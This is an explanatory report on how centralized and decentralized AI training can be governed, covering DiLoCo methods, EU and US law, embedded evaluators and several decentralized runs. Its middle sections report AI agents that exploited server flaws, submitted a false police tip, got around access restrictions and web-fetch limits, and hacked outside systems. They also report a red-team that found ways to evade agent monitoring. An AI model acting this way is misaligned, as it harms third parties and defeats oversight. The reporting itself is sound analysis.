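# Governing centralized and decentralized AI training: accountability, evaluations, provenance and safety measures

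## What is decentralized training, and what does it mean to govern it?

In decentralized training, several independent parties contribute computers to a single training run for an artificial intelligence (AI) model, usually over the ordinary internet. Most large models come from centralized training, in which one organization runs the whole process on computers it controls, usually at a single site. Since about 2024, several startups have been trying to show that decentralized training is practical, and their models have reached 72 billion parameters.

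The difference matters for policy because plans for overseeing advanced AI rely on training being centralized. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) attributes the appeal of centralized training to the fact that authorities can easily detect large data centers and few organizations own them. A regulator can contact the company behind the data center, which chose the data, wrote the code and holds the trained model. When many parties train a model together, it is less clear whom the regulator should contact, or whether anyone it contacts could do what it asks.

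### How training works

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which usually start out random and are adjusted during training. Computer chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the tokens that follow, and calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The full list of these calculations is called the gradient. An algorithm called an optimizer uses the gradient to calculate how far to move each weight to reduce the error. The weights are then updated, and the process repeats with the next batch.

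Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, to illustrate the scale of training. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 235,000 updates at 63 million tokens per batch.

Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so they can resume training after a hardware failure. For governance, it matters more that anyone who holds a complete checkpoint can run the model, test it, or train it further as they choose.

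The long first phase of training, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text fluently but does little else reliably. In the next phase, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Safety fine-tuning, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, also happens in this phase. A model's capabilities and safeguards may therefore come from different stages, and possibly from different people.

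### Why training needed one building

No single chip could train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers use thousands at once. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so that all copies take the same step and stay identical. This averaging happens at every update and involves a number for every weight in the model. Inside a data center, very fast cables carry this traffic. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in the Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that each connection adds a fixed delay as data enters and leaves it, and that longer distances mean more connections.

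Epoch AI works out what would happen over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Each participant has to send a gradient and receive one back, with 32 bits for each of the 671 billion values:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days per update

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

This includes only transmission time, not computing time. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that could synchronize over such a line in under ten minutes has about 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

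Faster home internet would not have closed a gap of that size. What changed the picture was a method that needs far fewer exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind whose title is short for Distributed Low-Communication training, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. One round goes as follows. Every site starts from the same shared weights, θ. Site i takes H ordinary training steps on its own portion of the data and arrives at different weights, θᵢ. It then reports the difference, θ − θᵢ, which engineers call a pseudo-gradient because it stands in for the gradient of a single step. The system averages the differences from all k sites,

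Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ),

and a second, "outer" optimizer uses Δ to move the shared weights. Every site receives the new version and the next round starts. The outer optimizer has momentum, meaning that it carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, and this worked much better in the experiments than plain averaging.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, a technique for learning from data on many consumer devices when the data can't be gathered in one place because of privacy or bandwidth limits.

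With 500 steps between exchanges (H = 500), Douillard and colleagues cut communication by a factor of 500. In their main test, a model of 150 million parameters trained across eight workers reached a perplexity of 15.02. A conventional run with the same computation and data, exchanging gradients at every step, reached 15.30. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Waiting longer between exchanges did modest harm, with perplexity 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps than at 50. These were small models, though, with at most 400 million parameters.

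In Epoch AI's example, one exchange every 500 steps would cut 5,000 years of transmission to about ten. Sending each value in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to a little over one year. Even fewer bits may be enough. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, found that a small network trained to completion needed about 5 bits per value, while a 70-million-parameter language model early in its training tolerated about 1. These results all come from simulations, and they don't show what a large model needs late in training, when errors are likely to matter most.

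Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces model quality as much as a 1.5-fold cut in computation. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a centralized run for the same result. That extrapolation goes far beyond the measurements, so it is better read as a warning that the penalty grows than as a forecast. Still, training over slow connections, once infeasible, is now feasible but inefficient.

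### Distributed and decentralized training

Large companies want decentralized training because it is easier to find enough electricity for the largest runs in several places than in one. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of these runs at well above 100 megawatts, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Startups and volunteers also want decentralized training, because they hope to pool enough scattered hardware to rival the large companies.

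People commonly use "decentralized training" for two different arrangements. The article in Transformer, which is mostly about companies that split a run among their own data centers, calls this decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training "distributed" when it uses several physically distant pools of computers under one central coordinator, and "decentralized" when a community provides the pools and there is no central coordinator.

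OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is cited as an example of distributed training. OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster, but not how far apart the clusters were. According to *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, Google had earlier trained its first Gemini models across several sites, using groups of 4,096 chips that each held one copy of the model. Those runs synchronized at every step, so they lacked DiLoCo's reduction in communication and relied on excellent connections. Microsoft's network between its AI data centers has a bandwidth of up to 400 terabits per second, more than six million times that of the home connection in Epoch AI's example.

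In November 2026, Core Automation carried out a training run across clusters about 9,000 miles apart. Axios (2026) describes Core Automation as a developer of models for continual learning (learning that continues after initial training), founded in 2026 by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek. Light in optical fiber travels at roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal needs at least 70 milliseconds to travel 9,000 miles one way. Chips that must synchronize several times a second would spend much of their time waiting.

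The 9,000 miles alone change little for governance, however, because one company is still accountable for the run, and a regulator with questions about the model knows whom to ask. Different countries' laws may apply at the two ends, but multinational firms are used to that complication. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply the computing power for a leading model, even across several locations.

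The term "decentralized" is harder to apply. Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training by the absence of a central coordinator, but acknowledge that no training protocol had fully reached that state. Their own example, INTELLECT-1, had the startup Prime Intellect behind it. Existing runs better fit a looser definition, in which training is decentralized when several independent parties contribute computers to one run, however much central coordination remains. Under this definition, the amount of central coordination has to be determined separately for each run.

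### Four questions to ask of any run

A training run can be centralized in some respects and decentralized in others, so it helps to ask separately who owns the computers, who may join, who coordinates the work, and who ends up holding the weights.

Ownership is the most visible of these but often the least informative. A developer can rent machines from several cloud companies and still make every decision about the model, and a thousand people can own the machines used in a run without having any say in what the model learns.

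Some runs are permissioned, meaning that someone must approve each contributor beforehand. Others are permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical requirements can join. Contributors to a permissionless run may be unknown, so there must be some way to check their work. For instance, the run may have validators, participants who score contributors' updates and decide which ones to use. The entry rule also affects who can obtain the model. In DiLoCo, every site receives a full copy of the current weights at the start of each round. If a permissionless run uses this method, anyone who joins can keep a copy of the model before the run has finished and before anyone has tested or safety-trained it.

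Coordination has two layers, which Kryś and colleagues call algorithmic and operational. The algorithmic layer is where updates are combined. The operational layer is whoever assigns the work, monitors the machines and sets the rules. The mathematics does not determine how either layer is set up. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, lets sites work at their own speed without waiting for one another, but keeps a central synchronizer that collects their results and sends back new weights. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes central synchronization instead, giving up exact agreement across the whole system and only keeping the differences between copies small. Both papers build on the same algorithm, but their systems have very different points of control. Even a run with no central server may have a small team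 that chose the model design and the training data, and for many purposes that team matters more than a server would.

The last question, about the weights, has three possible answers. A developer can keep them private, or a project can publish them, which makes the result an open-weight model. The third possibility depends on dividing up the model itself instead of the data. In this approach, called model parallelism, each participant holds only some of the weights and passes intermediate results to the next. It was originally meant to get around memory limits. At 32 bits per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 2.7 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. Taken further, the approach could produce an unextractable model, one whose full weights no participant can ever assemble. Such a model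 could be in use without anyone having a complete copy to give a tester.

The answers may also differ between stages of training. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by giving an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, further reinforcement learning with the help of more than 800 contributing machines. According to Epoch AI, these machines generated the practice attempts. Only this last stage was decentralized, so calling INTELLECT-2 a decentralized model is misleading about most of the computation that went into it.

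### What governing a model involves

Governing a trained model consists of five tasks: identifying who is responsible for it, obtaining information about it, testing it, requiring changes, and stopping it. Governments do some of this by law, while developers, outside evaluators and hosting companies do some of it voluntarily.

Identifying who is responsible means finding a person or organization that is accountable for the model and has enough control over it to act on that responsibility. Obtaining information means learning what data, code, computation and earlier models went into it, preferably from records that outsiders can check. Testing means examining what the model can do and how it behaves, which requires access to a working copy and, for more thorough methods, to the weights. Requiring changes means ordering that a fault be fixed or a safeguard added, and someone must have the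 skill to make the change and the means to get it into the copies people use.

Stopping can mean halting a training run or withdrawing a finished model, which are separate powers. Halting a run is harder when engineers have built the system to survive failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates 2.4 million chips, each of which fails about once a year. When the run was split among 16 groups, at least part of the system was training 99% of the time, compared with 42% for an undivided run that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Google wants that resilience to save computing time, and its system has a central synchronizer that is an obvious place to stop a run. In a peer-to-peer network, where machines coordinate directly with one another, the same resilience would make it harder to end a run by removing machines one at a time.

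Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, so withdrawing the model can fail even if the company trained it in one building with its own staff. Kryś and colleagues add that running a powerful model at scale still takes specialized hardware, most of it in large data centers, so authorities keep some control over its use. Some of what people fear from decentralized training is therefore already true of open-weight models, and it would be a mistake to count it as a new risk.

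The five tasks depend on different answers to the four questions. A tester mainly needs the weights and can do a lot without knowing who owned the machines. A regulator looking for someone to hold responsible mainly needs a coordinator. So a training run might be easy to govern in one respect and nearly impossible in another.

Having a single developer also doesn't guarantee that anyone performs these tasks well. A company can know exactly how it made a model and decline to tell anyone, and it can grow so powerful that outsiders struggle to make it disclose this. Kryś and colleagues list reducing this concentration of power as a possible benefit of decentralized training, but they take no position on whether decentralizing AI is good overall. Since both arrangements are imperfect, comparing them means asking which of the five tasks depend on having one accountable developer, which can be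 done by others when a model has many makers, and what would be lost or gained in the change.

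## What does a single accountable developer make possible?

A company that trains its own model can answer for it, document it, let others test it, change it and shut it down. A government can therefore hold one easily found organization responsible for all five tasks of governing a model. Laws now cover some of these tasks, but others, including most of the access that outsiders have had to the leading companies, depend on promises that the companies could withdraw.

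### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places detailed duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Regulators therefore don't need an investigation to find someone responsible. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), or once the provider learns that it will. Above that amount of computation, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

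According to the European Commission, providers must keep technical documentation on a model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The public mainly gets a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, which includes trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. These duties begin when pre-training begins, so they cover models that nobody outside the company has used.

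A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. If it opts out of a chapter, it has to prove its compliance in that area another way. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand information, require safeguards, order a company to recall a model, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. All five tasks therefore have some basis in law in Europe, but the company still does most of the work, including running the required evaluations and writing the documentation that the regulator reads.

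California and New York have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies this large. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to involve any.

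New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It is scheduled to take effect on January 1, 2027. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or the courts can set aside a state law, not an executive order.

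The White House has also sought voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

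### Testing from inside the company

Outside evaluators used to get brief access to a model when it was nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported this kind of testing since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of the model's hacking ability and tendency to deceive, among other things.

In a more recent example, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR signed off on the final text.

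Another agreement from before October let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under these terms. They based their review only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto still made the published reviews less reassuring as a group, because readers could not tell whether a company had blocked a harsher one.

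On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that METR staff would work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Six of them have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access* (Syzov, 2026) reports that the company also gave up its veto. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed with METR beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, without revealing what they cover.

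Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Their daily work is similar, but a bank examiner works for a regulator and doesn't need the bank's invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), an essay written after Anthropic had promised the access but before it announced the terms, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal ties to the people it would be checking. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The October terms answer part of the criticism by letting METR publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, but they don't give METR any power to make the company act on those findings.

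In November 2026, OpenAI arranged its own embedded assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. "Confidential information" sounds broader than Anthropic's fixed categories, although much depends on how OpenAI uses its right to redact. METR is part of both companies' plans, so one fairly small nonprofit is now supposed to examine two competing developers from the inside.

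Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for their work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for embedded evaluation. The money could relieve the shortage of evaluators that Gyges described, but it would also make a large part of the new profession dependent on the companies it examines. Anthropic's own criteria for independent evaluators rule out holding equity in the company they evaluate.

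Access also doesn't guarantee a good test. Evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests too, according to Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests are hard to repeat when only six people have been allowed to see the evidence.

### Changing and stopping a model

A single developer can act quickly on what evaluators find. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two researchers tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that the system didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI has since said it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. It could make this change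 everywhere at once because it controls all the machines and the software on them.

The same control lets a company pause or slow development. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development on August 7 after internal tests found that the model had become much better at coding and hacking. Eleven days later, according to the following week's issue of *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It did so because, to the company's surprise, one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face during testing in July.

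OpenAI ran the tests that led to the August 7 pause, decided the results were bad enough to stop, and could decide when to resume. By mid-November a later version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked in the top two in a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI may well have fixed what worried it. But a voluntary pause shows only that someone can stop the run. It is little evidence of whether the company would stop if a regulator wanted it to and the company disagreed. The AI Office's power to order a recall exists for that situation.

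### Claude and the police tip line

An incident that Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026 involved all of these tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude on real computer systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

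Anthropic observed these actions in its own evaluations and its staff's everyday use of Claude. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The company briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, and withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request. It judged the real-world effects minimal and the behavior less serious than a set of break-ins it had disclosed over the summer.

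*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam, so it probably misled nobody, but the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect the submission and tell them. A false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or point them toward an innocent person, and during those two months the police had little chance of learning on their own that an AI had written the tip.

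Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As with OpenAI's monitoring, one company could make the change everywhere on its own. It also had records to search and could tell the agencies what had happened. However, having a single developer did not ensure that anyone searched those records promptly.

Anthropic had run into this difficulty before, with the summer break-ins. They occurred during hacking tests built by an outside partner, whose instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases. AI agents first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of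 what the models had done, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Few organizations could search on that scale, and Anthropic could because its records were in one place. But the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and it was discovered because outsiders were about to look. The final check also relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat it.

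Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had improved its containment and monitoring and drawn up practices for outside firms that run its tests. The company also blamed the models, which had explained away evidence that something was wrong and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Those are faults of training, which the developer is in the best position to correct.

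### When the company holds the evidence

Outsiders can't search Anthropic's records, so they depend on what the company tells them. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months as part of its safety policy. The August 2026 edition covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to examine each model before the next one arrives.

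Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public report with the private version that METR read. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

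The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was more reassuring than the private version. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this sort of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by July 15, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

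An earlier review found weaker evidence for a similar conclusion. In May, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The argument drew on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Even when a company's conclusion is right, outsiders who see only the conclusion can't tell whether the company had good evidence for it.

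Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a much deeper study of the acceleration, which METR published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

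Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the acceleration. The public evidence is mainly a trend in benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate from that trend ranges from 1.1, which would mean that hardly anything had changed, to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes it.

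Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The check would have shown whether that division matched the company's stated priorities.

For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR had started the work in August, before that announcement, so the study is a poor test of the newer terms. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't explain why only Anthropic and an evaluator it invited should see the evidence, since a regulator could read the same material in confidence.

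METR was free to tell readers that most of the best evidence was missing, a freedom the earlier arrangements didn't guarantee. Its staff could also draw conclusions in public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that outside scrutiny had some effect.

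Evaluators who depend on companies' invitations have reason to be careful about criticizing them. Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure and review are sensible precautions, but a government inspector would normally work under binding rules about such offers.

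A company's own staff also know what it is leaving out, and they risk more by speaking. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Korbak had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he considered talking to METR part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and the public record doesn't settle who is right.

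The dispute exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, which now depend on employees being willing to talk to them.

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing METR's study. He wants Congress to see the unredacted version and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company for it. Congress knows where to send the subpoena because one company has the evidence. Sending it is still a political decision, which legislators may be reluctant to make.

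## Who actually controls a decentralized training run?

A company that trains its own model chooses the design and data, decides whose machines take part, stores the checkpoints, pays for the work, does the fine-tuning and decides whether to release the weights. Someone has to do these things in a decentralized run too. The organizers of INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B have published detailed accounts of how they did them. In each run, contributors supplied much of the computing power, but a startup made most of the decisions. The three startups did not all keep the same powers.

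### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) argues that concentrating AI development in a few companies and states creates "significant points of control" and offers decentralized training as a remedy, but the INTELLECT-1 run itself had several such points.

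Thirty approved sponsors donated computers to this permissioned run. Up to 14 machines were active at a time, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The acknowledgements list companies such as Hugging Face and people identified only by online names such as "kiteman" and "toptickcrypto". Prime Intellect may have known who these people were, but the public doesn't, so an outsider may not learn much even from a list of approved contributors.

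Prime Intellect based the model on the design of Meta's Llama 3 and mixed the training data from five existing datasets. When the run was about 80% complete, the company raised the share of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, from 55% to 80% and removed two other datasets, one of them mathematical. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no vote among contributors on this or any other choice.

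Combining the updates was the most decentralized part. The machines formed a ring and passed partial sums from one to the next until every machine had the average, so no central server did the averaging. Nobody scored the updates, so once Prime Intellect had approved a machine, its updates counted for as long as it stayed connected.

The ring still relied on some central equipment. Each machine sent a signal to a master store every two seconds, and the system dropped any machine that sent no signal for six seconds. All the machines communicated over one private network, and whoever administers such a network can usually remove a machine from it. When four of twelve machines disappeared at once and training became unstable, the team stepped in and decided to go back to a saved checkpoint.

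Prime Intellect could not have kept the weights secret without the cooperation of every contributor, because each one had a complete and recent copy of the model. A new machine joined by downloading a full checkpoint directly from another contributor, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Prime Intellect eventually published the weights, the intermediate checkpoints, the data and the code. It also fine-tuned the model after the distributed run, using tools from Arcee AI.

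Outsiders had an even narrower role in Prime Intellect's next model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that their machines generated practice attempts, while trusted central machines computed every change to the weights.

### Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call INTELLECT-1 "whitelisted" and present their own run as a more democratic alternative, because anyone with suitable hardware could join. Most of them worked for the startup Covenant AI, which ran the project on Subnet 3 of Bittensor. Bittensor is a network that rewards people in a cryptocurrency called TAO for supplying computing power and other services, and each of its many subnets has its own task and rules. According to Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant AI was building three linked platforms on Bittensor, for pre-training, renting out computers, and reinforcement learning.

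Covenant AI announced the finished model on March 10, 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took it seriously as a challenge to the economics of AI, but he judged in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that it only matched LLaMA 2, which Meta had released in 2023.

Joining required no approval, but it did require at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few individuals own. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and the true number may be higher because an identity on Bittensor can pass from one owner to another. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round. The run used an average of 16.9 of these updates, with a maximum of 20, and discarded the rest, about three in ten.

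A validator made that selection. It checked whether an update improved the model's predictions, and it penalized contributors who seemed not to have trained on their assigned data. It then told everyone which updates to download and apply. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single contributor could dominate a round.

Open entry let people work on the model and earn rewards, but gave them no say over the data or what the model learned from it. Covenant AI had converted the text into tokens beforehand and stored it in portions, and each contributor worked on the portions it received. A contributor who trained on other data would have risked a negative score.

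Lidin and colleagues also intervened twice during the run to adjust the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Around step 80,000, fewer contributors were taking part than the schedule required, so the team stopped lowering the rate for 13,500 steps to give the run more time. Around step 110,000, progress stalled, and they cut the rate used for the combined updates from 1 to 0.65. Each contributor applied the combined update on its own machines, so the second change could work only if all of them adopted it. A small team could therefore still change the behavior of every machine in a run that anyone could join.

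The run also depended on an outside company, the large internet infrastructure provider Cloudflare. Contributors uploaded their updates to their own Cloudflare storage, and everyone else downloaded the selected updates from there. Contributors therefore didn't have to connect directly to one another, and Cloudflare could distribute the files quickly. Covenant AI could presumably have used another provider, but switching mid-run would have taken work.

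As in INTELLECT-1, every contributor held the complete model. Covenant AI published the final weights and intermediate checkpoints under the Apache license, which lets anyone use and modify them. It fine-tuned the chat version outside the open run.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI controlled the training but not Bittensor, the network that paid its contributors. The company left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, a month after announcing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, calling Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie".

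Upgrades to Bittensor's software go through an account that three people manage jointly. Dare called this arrangement "decentralization theatre", alleging that the co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of suspending "emissions" (the new tokens that Bittensor pays out to subnets) to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and selling large amounts of tokens at moments chosen to put pressure on it.

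Steeves replied the next day that he had no ability to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because, he said, the subnets weren't running. He said the sales affected emissions only as anyone's trades would, and amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, because he said Dare was removing honest criticism, and said he later restored the ability. He also said he didn't know what Dare meant about the infrastructure. He did not respond to the charge that he controlled the group of three.

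Outsiders can't easily check who is right about the four acts. But Steeves's own defense shows that richer participants have more power over who gets paid. If trading a subnet's tokens changes its emissions, someone with large holdings can reduce a training project's income without any special permission, even if Bittensor's rules treat all token holders alike.

The market also seemed to think that one team mattered a great deal. TAO fell 15% within two hours of Dare's announcement.

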